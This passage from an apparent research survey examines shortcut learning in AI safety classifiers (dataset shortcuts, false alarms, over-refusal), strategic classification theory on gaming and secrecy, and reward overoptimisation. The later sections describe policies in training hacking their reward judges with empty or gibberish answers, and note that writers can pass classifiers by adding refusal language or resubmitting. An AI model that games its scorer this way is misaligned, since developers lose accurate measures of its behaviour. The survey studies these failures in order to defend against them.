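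Fomin measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which divides the pooled prompts into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

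Ordinary cross-validation gives such a high figure because every dataset appears in both training and testing. Six of the datasets that Fomin held out contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can infer the label. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Always guessing the more common label in a prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time.

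Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar attacks rather than shortcuts, because leaving out a dataset can remove a kind of attack that occurs nowhere else. But this can't explain the whole drop. The probe caught 90.8% of the prompts in one left-out collection of harmful requests and 42.8% in another, and leaving out a whole category of attack lowered the AUC by only a further 2.8 points. Single-label datasets can't explain the whole drop either, because accuracy fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained a substantial share of both labels.

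To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers. Nearly all of them are zero for any given text, and each is meant to correspond to one recognisable concept. A probe trained on this list gives every feature j a weight w_j. Retraining it without dataset i gives a new weight, w_j^(−i). The feature's *retention* is the lowest ratio of the two over all the datasets:

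r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight when all the datasets are present. A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 1.8 at worst has a retention of 0.9. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.06, the retention is 0.03, and nearly all of the feature's influence depended on that dataset. Fomin classed features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B.

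These percentages depend on the cut-off. Llama's is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Retention also can't distinguish a feature that detects one dataset's formatting from one that detects a real attack found only in that dataset. Still, it identifies shortcuts that a simpler check on the pooled data would miss. In that data, six of Llama's 14 shortcut features fired much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they looked like good evidence of an attack.

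Removing all 14 features changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap between the two kinds of test.

None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap either. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the two labels, and penalising the classifier for representations that revealed the dataset. The effects ranged from a loss of 1.75 percentage points to a gain of 0.7. The biggest loss came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The targeted removal raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and lowered it by 34 points on another of attacks through software tools. According to Fomin, the directions that identify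 datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks, so deleting the first also damages the second.

Probes can also depend heavily on vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUC of safety probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the prompts were altered to remove lexical cues. A probe with no useful information left would score about 0.5. These probes instead ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones more than 90% of the time, so the alteration may also have introduced a misleading signal.

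### False alarms from names and reclaimed slurs

Safety classifiers can also flag harmless text because of its vocabulary. Early examples came from toxicity classifiers, an older kind of safety classifier for online comments. If most training comments that mention a social group are attacks on it, the group's name predicts the toxic label. The classifier may then flag a comment in which someone merely mentions belonging to the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs (insults a targeted group has adopted for its own use), cites early work on gender bias in detecting abusive language and racial bias in detecting hate speech.

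Current models still make such mistakes. One test item in *Safety-Flag* (2026) is a harmless sentence in which someone says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, but Gemma-2-9B did not.

A single sentence can't show how often a group's name causes a false alarm, and comparisons between groups can mislead if their test sentences differ. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 false alarms about Black people came from reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the comparison controlled for wording, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

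Most of the original gap therefore came from the choice of test sentences. Classifiers still wrongly flag speakers who use reclaimed slurs, but the slur triggers the false alarm more than the group's identity does. The same study found that classifiers made errors at similar rates for all groups on counter-speech, which may quote hateful language to oppose it. But groups still differed in how often classifiers missed harmful text when the wording was the same, so identity did affect that error.

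### Alarming words in harmless requests

Newer tests measure false alarms on requests to language models. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts with words that would be alarming in another context, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Developers often call these false alarms over-refusal, because they make the whole system refuse legitimate requests.

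The two tests can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that WildGuard's precision was 98.4% on XSTest and 39.9% on OR-Bench. To explain the difference, they measured how strongly each word w in WildGuard's training prompts was associated with each label y:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y|w) / p(y))

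This quantity, local mutual information, is high for words that are both common and predictive of a label. Question words ranked high for the safe label because safe prompts in the training data are often questions, while harmful ones are often commands. In XSTest's harmless prompts, 29% of the words were typical of safe training prompts and 13% of harmful ones, similar to the proportions in the safe training prompts. In OR-Bench's harmless prompts, the proportions were 15% and 30%. WildGuard did well on harmless prompts with vocabulary typical of safe training prompts and badly on those without it.

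Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a test contains, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. A better comparison is with Llama Guard 3, which reached a precision of 72.5% on the same OR-Bench prompts, though it flagged fewer of the harmful ones (81.8% against 99.2%). WildGuard also does more than count words, since it flagged 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest even though they had an even larger share of words typical of safe prompts (36%).

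Meaningless strings of words provide more direct evidence. Tasawong and colleagues strung together random words associated with the harmful label and gave the strings to WildGuard and NemoGuard, another safety classifier. As the strings grew longer, both classifiers generally flagged more of them than they did strings of arbitrary words. The strings contained no request to misinterpret, so the words themselves must have raised the score.

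Reducing the influence of such words has a drawback, because they also help a classifier find real harm. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled each prompt's words, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, then subtracted a weighted part of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. When they corrected for words associated with harm, WildGuard's precision, averaged over six benchmarks, rose from 69.2% to 75.0%, but its recall fell from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for words associated with safety raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%.

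Training can also make both errors worse at once. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes AI agents trained on examples in which certain keywords were correlated with attacks. After training, the agents detected fewer attacks and raised many more false alarms.

### How training creates new false alarms

Many classifiers now do well on XSTest. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 4.8% for its classifier, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.0% for a related one. But further training can undo such results, even when it looks harmless by ordinary measures.

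In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 harmful requests and 1,350 ordinary harmless ones. Alarming words appeared in the harmful training examples but almost never in the harmless ones. After fine-tuning, false alarms rose from 0.4% to 13.7% on the XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound alarming. On ordinary harmless prompts, false alarms fell from 1.4% to 0.6%, so a developer who tested only on those would have concluded that the classifier had improved.

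Training a classifier on harmless prompts that look harmful, in order to reduce false alarms, can make it miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, and the false-alarm rate on XSTest fell only to 9.6%. Recall on indirectly worded harmful requests that the protected language model would answer fell from 42% to 4%. The OR-Bench prompts were indirect in style and all labeled safe, so the classifier learned to treat indirectness as a sign of safety. Four existing classifiers that Karne tested also flagged fewer harmful requests when the wording was less explicit but the intent stayed the same.

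Karne produced the reverse mistake just as easily. When the harmful requests in the training data varied in directness but the harmless ones stayed ordinary, the classifier flagged 16.1% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests with the same range of directness cut this to 1.1%. In both experiments, the classifier learned to predict a label from a style that appeared only under that label. Refusals in WildGuardMix have the same one-sided distribution.

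### Whether false alarms or missed harm dominate

Benchmark results differ on whether false alarms or missed harm is the larger problem. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 safety classifiers on the prompts, reasoning and answers of language models that reason step by step. The ShieldGemma family and Llama Guard 2 had much higher rates of false alarms than of missed harm. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on texts based on the safety policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. For each harmful text, they created a harmless counterpart on the same topic. This should have made false alarms likely, but the classifiers often erred towards missing harm.

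Both studies include ShieldGemma. Kang and colleagues found that its 9-billion-parameter version caught only 1% of the harmful texts about finance and 52% of those about cybersecurity. An operator who looked only at *TRACE* would want to raise ShieldGemma's threshold to reduce false alarms, but in an application like finance, that would remove some of its few correct detections.

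## What happens when people can adapt to a classifier?

When a classifier determines which posts appear or which requests get an answer, people have a reason to change what they write. The theory of this adaptation, called strategic classification, grew out of problems like spam filtering, credit scoring and university admissions. Its basic remedy is to anticipate the changes and make the rule stricter. That works when the feature is hard to change, but wording is usually easy to change.

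### A game between a designer and applicants

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces the problem with an example from school admissions. Children tend to do better at school when their parents own more books, so the number of books is a useful predictor. But parents who know that a school counts books can buy ones that nobody reads.

Research on strategic classification treats this as a game. A designer publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people by their features. A person with features x sees the rule and can change x to y at a cost c(x, y), which the designer also knows. The person picks the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). The designer looks for the rule whose decisions, after everyone has responded, will be most accurate about people as they were before the change.

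Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting in and will pay anything less than that. If acceptance is worth 1 and rejection 0, the best response is

move to the cheapest accepted point y if f rejects x and c(x, y) < 1; otherwise stay at x

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable", which roughly means that every state has a price and people pay the difference when they move to a more expensive one. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and going back is free. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs seem unrealistic because, between any two points, moving in one direction is always free. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so an efficient method probably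 doesn't exist.

### An example with one feature

Suppose people's original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with 0.6 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort and raising a score takes 5 units per point, so people will raise their scores by up to 1/5 = 0.2 to be accepted. If the designer sets the threshold at 0.6, everyone from 0.4 upwards gets in, and 20% of all decisions are wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, only qualified people get in, because 0.6 is the lowest score from which it is worth reaching the threshold. But qualified people between 0.6 and 0.8 must now work to be accepted, and someone at 0.7 needs 0.5 units of effort.

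If moving costs 0.5 per unit, it is worthwhile for distances up to 2 units, twice the length of the scale. Even someone at 0 can reach 1 at a cost of 0.5, so every threshold on the scale admits everyone. Only 0.4 of the scale lies above the intended cut, so the remedy works fully only if moving costs at least 2.5 per unit.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, derive the general form for a classifier that adds up weighted features. The threshold has to rise by

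benefit of acceptance × the highest ratio of weight to unit cost among the features

The feature that adds the most points per unit of effort therefore determines how far the threshold must shift. In the earlier example of an agent dividing effort between quality and a surface feature, the ratios were 0.5 for quality and 10 for the surface feature. If acceptance is worth 1 unit of effort, the threshold must rise by 10 points, entirely because of the surface feature. The formula also assumes that everyone can raise their score by that much. A text that already contains a polite refusal gains little from another, so a higher threshold could reject honest writers who have nothing left to add.

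### What a stricter rule costs qualified people

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define social burden as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, improving on the original threshold's accuracy always increases this burden. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 halves the errors to 10%, with a burden of 0.06. A threshold of 0.8 eliminates the errors but increases the burden to 0.25. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should often choose an intermediate threshold. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that this gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate.

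### When adapting makes people better

A strict threshold does less harm when people raise their scores by actually improving. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, observe that a designer can then reach zero error with a threshold that is only approximately right. In the example, if people can improve by up to 0.2, every threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 works, because everyone accepted has reached the standard. Only 0.8 worked when people were purely gaming the classifier. Attias and colleagues don't count it as an error when people who were already qualified have to make extra effort.

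People can often both game a classifier and improve. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) presents a linear model in which some features reflect real improvement and others only gaming. If the easiest way to gain points is to improve, the designer can publish the true standard unchanged. If it is to game, raising the threshold still classifies everyone correctly, but it wastes the chance to get people to improve. In this model, it is NP-hard to find the rule that accepts as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified.

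Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, are more optimistic. They find that a firm that anticipates both manipulation and improvement sets stricter thresholds, and that more people then choose to improve. Their analysis assumes that improvement takes more effort than manipulation but tends to raise the score further. That assumption is doubtful for text scorers, since a refusal takes almost no effort to add, and Feng and colleagues found that adding one can be enough to change a verdict. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh acknowledge that when manipulation is both easier and more effective, it is always the better choice.

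Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that the most accurate threshold for people who may improve lies between the original one and the fully shifted one. They assume that the relation between features and outcomes in the data still holds after people adapt. For example, if borrowers with a certain qualification repay more often, the assumption implies that anyone who acquires it becomes more likely to repay. The data alone can't confirm this causal assumption.

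### Why designing for improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues argue that designers who want people to improve can't avoid such causal questions. Their argument uses a hypothetical procedure that takes data and a list of how hard each feature is to change. It either returns a classifier that makes people improve on average or reports that none exists. A designer could apply it to the earlier example of open-source contributions and engineering skill when nobody knows which causes the other. The designer asks the procedure to raise skill, and specifies that contributions take no effort to change and everything else is prohibitively hard to change.

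If contributing builds skill, a suitable classifier exists and the procedure must return one. If skill only leads people to contribute, changing their contributions doesn't change their skill, so the procedure must report failure. Either result shows which one causes the other. Repeating the test for every linked pair of variables gives the direction of every link, which observational data generally can't do. A procedure that is always correct must therefore have some source of causal knowledge.

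The proof requires the procedure to work for any target and any costs, including artificial ones. A real designer has one target and one population, and might find a good classifier by luck. The proof also assumes that we already know which variables are linked, and that if one variable causes another, some change to the first will raise the average of the second. Miller and colleagues show that the second assumption holds in a broad family of models, but they also give a counterexample. If quality equals the feature multiplied by a random factor that averages zero, the feature affects quality, but no change to it raises average quality. They say their results are not "hardness results per se", and conclude only that designing for improvement without causal reasoning is unlikely to succeed.

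The argument also applies to work that doesn't mention causes. Milli and colleagues assume a cost function in which raising one's chance of a good outcome takes more effort the larger the increase, and lowering it takes none. Miller and colleagues prove that constructing such a cost function from data would also reveal causal directions, so Milli and colleagues' theorem about social burden depends on causal knowledge too.

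This knowledge is often easier to get for text, because a designer can show readers a passage before and after a change and ask whether the change made it better or safer. Judging the effect of a change is harder when the classifier or reward model is meant to measure something outside the text, such as whether the person making a request intends harm.

### Is gaming always illegitimate?

An adaptation can count as gaming without being wrong. Hardt and colleagues use "gaming" for methods that give an unintended advantage but are neither dishonest nor against the rules. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, however, use cheating in an exam as an example of manipulation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the labels often carry a moral judgement, usually from the operator's point of view. They cite Burrell and colleagues (2019), who argue that gaming can be a way for people to control a decision rule,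 and that this control can be legitimate even if it improves nothing.

The example with one feature supports that view. When the threshold is 0.8, a qualified person who makes the effort to move from 0.7 to 0.8 doesn't become more qualified, so the move is gaming by definition. Yet the designer relies on the move to classify that person correctly. Similarly, a writer whose harmless post is flagged for a reclaimed slur may reword it until it passes, and the rewording corrects the classifier's mistake. The distinction between gaming and improvement helps predict what a score will measure after people adapt, but it is a poor guide to whom an operator should punish.

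### How well the model fits text

Rewording usually takes little effort, so text is close to the version of the example in which no threshold works. But how much a writer loses by changing the text also depends on what they want to achieve. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and based the cost of each change on the revenue a spammer would lose. Removing a link to malware was expensive because the message would no longer serve its purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when their cost estimates were quite inaccurate and the spammers gamed only a little.

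By the same reasoning, refusal language is a weak sign of safety because a writer gives up nothing by adding it. A classifier is harder to game if it relies on features that a writer can't remove without defeating the purpose of the text.

Classifiers are also harder to learn when people can reword a message in many ways. In *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove that any class of rules that can be learned from ordinary examples can also be learned when people adapt, provided each person can choose from at most k altered inputs. The number of training examples needed grows only with log k. But if the classifier has to learn while in use and sees only the altered inputs, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k. If 20 words in a message each have two substitutes, the message has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, versions. The natural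 logarithm of that number is only about 22, but a limit on mistakes proportional to the number itself would be in the billions, which is too high to be useful.

People adapt to automated decisions. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite studies in which job and school applicants presented themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assessed them, and social media users changed how they posted to influence what the platform showed. These studies concern selection and ranking, so they are only indirect evidence about how people reword posts to get past a moderation filter.

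But most users of a text classifier aren't trying to get past it, and Milli and colleagues doubt that people find the best response in practice. A policy under gradient training can come closer. If only one person in ten adapts in the example, the original threshold of 0.6 gets 2% of decisions wrong. The threshold of 0.8, which was meant to correct for adaptation, gets 18% wrong because it rejects qualified people who don't adapt. The stricter threshold is more accurate only if more than half of the people adapt. With a safety classifier, it would wrongly reject ordinary users whose harmless requests look somewhat suspicious.

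An operator may still choose a strict classifier if missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, since a few determined people can cause most of the harm. Safety classifiers generally perform much worse in tests where an adversary adapts to them than in tests on a fixed set of texts.

### Keeping the rule secret

Hardt and colleagues call keeping a classifier secret to prevent gaming "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign in Germany that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit score.

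Secrecy can also harm the designer. Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus the error rate when they know the rule. Suppose the threshold in the example is 0.8 but people believe it is 0.78. Those who adapt stop at 0.78, those already between 0.78 and 0.8 see no need to move, and the rule rejects both groups. Every qualified person between 0.6 and 0.8 is rejected, so an error of 0.02 in people's estimate makes 20% of all decisions wrong. Small errors have large effects because people who adapt tend to stop as soon as they think they have done enough. If people instead believe the threshold is 0.82, only the 2% between 0.60 and 0.62 are wrongly rejected.

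Secrecy can also reduce errors. If the designer had kept the threshold at 0.6 and people believed it was 0.58, unqualified people would stop short of it and every decision would be right. So secrecy can make a rule more accurate if the rule makes no allowance for adaptation, but less accurate if it does. In experiments on loan applications, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy could increase errors considerably, and that it could do more harm to people with few social connections, who had less information about the rule.

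Repeating the decisions does little to reduce the problem. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of past rules. In one of its results, hiding the current rule multiplies the bound on the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where a higher γ gives older rules more weight. When γ is 0.9, the bound is ten times as high.

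A designer can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) finds that this is sometimes the best policy, and gives the example of a technology firm that tells candidates which topics will come up in an interview. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) treats the choice of what to reveal as part of training the classifier.

These results apply less well to a text classifier that anyone can query. Users can test the exact text before posting it, so keeping the threshold secret gives the operator little protection.

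### Making the rule random

A designer can also accept people with a probability that rises gradually with their score. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that this can remove the reason to adapt. In the example, suppose the probability rises from 0 at a score of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7. Moving up by 0.1 then raises the probability by at most 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody gains by it. The rule gets 5% of decisions wrong, but no one bears any cost of adapting. Braverman and Garg measure efficiency as accuracy minus the total cost to qualified people. The random rule has an efficiency of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the fixed threshold of 0.8.

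Features that are easy to produce remove most of this advantage. If the effort of moving is 0.5 per unit, the probability of acceptance can rise by only 0.5 over the whole scale before people start to move. A rule that goes from 0 at the bottom to 0.5 at the top gets 33% of decisions wrong, which is not much better than the 40% from rejecting everyone.

A random rule is also hard to maintain. Once nobody adapts, the designer can do better by quietly going back to the fixed threshold of 0.6, and people who expect this will start adapting again. Braverman and Garg add that the law may require the same outcome for applicants with identical features, which a random rule doesn't guarantee. They suggest making the features noisier instead, because a designer who never sees the precise score can't quietly remove the randomness.

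Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, draw a new classifier at random for each decision instead of using a fixed one. The best random rule can't be worse than the best fixed rule, because a fixed rule is a special case of a random one. They prove that it is strictly better if the best fixed rule still makes errors and there are two equally good fixed rules for which no single response is the best way to game both.

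Text often fails the second condition, because a writer can put the features that each classifier favours into the same message. A writer would find it harder to satisfy two classifiers with opposite biases, such as one that favours long answers and one that favours short ones.

All of this depends on people not knowing the draw in advance. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) reports that a designer who has to learn the rule from a sequence of adapting people can do better by revealing the draw. If the designer hides it, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best fixed rule may grow in proportion to the number of decisions, whereas revealing it allows slower growth. The two results are compatible because Braverman and Garg assume that the designer already knows the population and how hard it is for people to change their features.

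In these models, each person also gets a single attempt, while users of a text classifier can often resubmit. If a random rule passes a text 10% of the time and makes a fresh draw at each submission, the text has an 88% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

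## When does a model in training find and exploit a flaw in its scorer?

A policy in training can exploit a flaw in its scorer only after it happens to produce a response that benefits from the flaw. It has no idea beforehand of what to change, whereas people who adapt to a classifier usually have some. Researchers first studied this process by measuring how far a policy can move before its true quality falls. More recently, they have tried to predict, before training starts, which flaw a policy will exploit first.

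### The rise and fall of the true reward

Tracking true quality throughout training would be expensive because people would have to rate responses at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

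The gold reward rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises, and β sets how quickly further movement erodes the gain. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope would be infinite.

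Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and the gain there is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and the gain there is β times that distance. The gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

Some invented values show how differently the two peaks respond to a change in β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.5, or about 20 nats. If a better proxy cut both values of β by a quarter, the best-of-n peak would move from 2.5 to 3.3, while the reinforcement learning peak would move from 4.5 to 10.3 because it depends exponentially on α/β. A small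 error in estimating β can therefore make the predicted peak of a training run very inaccurate.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve a model and to make it worse. The same KL divergence can therefore mean very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

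Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true reward rises by a fixed share of every gain in the proxy:

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, true reward rises by half a point for each point of proxy reward, so it never starts to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the policy producing text increasingly unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but not at the lengths the policy eventually reaches.

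### What later work confirmed and revised

The formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true quality. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about as well. The general pattern, in which true quality rises and then falls, is therefore better established than the exact formula.

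The fall itself doesn't always appear, as the levelling-off in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* showed.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model of training, that the gain in true reward can be at most

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

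where σ is the spread of the true reward, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two quantities, the limit grows with √K, which is Gao's d, so the initial rise in the older curves has a theoretical basis. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise the limit.

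They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The returns from more data are therefore very small, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

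Rewards in the theoretical model are random draws that no surface feature predicts. Even a scorer without shortcuts would therefore stop being useful beyond some distance, because its data contain too little information. The formula is an upper limit and doesn't predict when the true reward will fall. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates reinforcement learning, so the rule for data is still untested on policies whose weights change during training.

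### A flaw that no policy exploited

These curves describe total optimisation and total quality. Neither the curves nor a list of a scorer's flaws shows which flaw a policy will exploit.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics. A program checked each answer against the correct one, and a small language model judged the answers the program rejected. Fine-tuning this judge for the task raised its recall on a fixed test set from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, which the judge often marked as correct.

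The original judge had the same kind of flaw. In a static test, it accepted 23.6% of answers made up of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers, but the policy never exploited the flaw. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to do so.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simpler explanation. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the pattern's exposure:

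exposure = rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern × judge's false acceptance rate for it

Multiplying this by the number of responses in a training step gives the pattern's expected number of rewards per step. In their experiments, each step has 256 responses, eight for each of 32 prompts. A pattern that the policy produces 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy produces 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 1.2. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, although the judge is more likely to accept the second. The exposure figures below are in rewards per step.

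Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 14 kinds of empty answer, mostly taken from Huang and colleagues. These answers include a lone punctuation mark, a bare claim that the answer is correct, and the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such answers by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so even a judge that accepted every one would have rewarded an average of fewer than 0.03 empty answers per step.

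The researchers therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on which of three groups it was in. The researchers rotated these percentages among the groups across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage. A judge's false acceptance rate for a pattern is the same in all three versions, so if a different pattern comes to dominate, the likely cause is the change in how often the policy initially produces each one.

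They then measured both factors by sampling each fine-tuned policy 4,000 times on each set of prompts and showing each judge every pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They recorded the exposures before starting training, which used the judge's verdict as the sole reward. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that contained it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two evaluations in a row.

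The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each, using seven judges, and exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of the false acceptance rate and the production rate. That pattern had the highest false acceptance rate in 6 runs, the highest production rate in 2, and neither in 5. Three of the judges were not used to set up the analysis, and the first pattern exploited also had the highest exposure in all 5 of their runs with exploitation.

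Across all the patterns in the runs with the four main judges, the false acceptance rate still separated exploited from unexploited patterns well, with an AUC of 0.937, against 0.974 for exposure. An audit of the judge alone would give a good list of patterns likely to be exploited but would often rank the wrong one first. The judge's ordinary accuracy did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379.

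Exposure also explains why the two judges in the earlier study had different results. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge, and a bare opening phrase on 61%, compared with 37%. Training on hard prompts from the same three starting policies led to exploitation of the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and of the original judge in one. Policy strength was the same for both judges, so it can't explain this difference, though it may have contributed in Huang's runs.

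### Predictions recorded in advance

A pattern could win in every run of one experiment because of some quirk of the design, so Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before starting them. In six of these runs, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern, while one of the two factors in exposure, taken alone, favoured the other. The table shows one run for each of the three pairs.

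| Planted pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | step 82 | step 60 |
| Empty explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | | |
| Punctuation mark | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | step 62 | step 40 |
| Bare opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | | |
| Empty explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | step 84 | step 60 |
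| Imitation system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | | |

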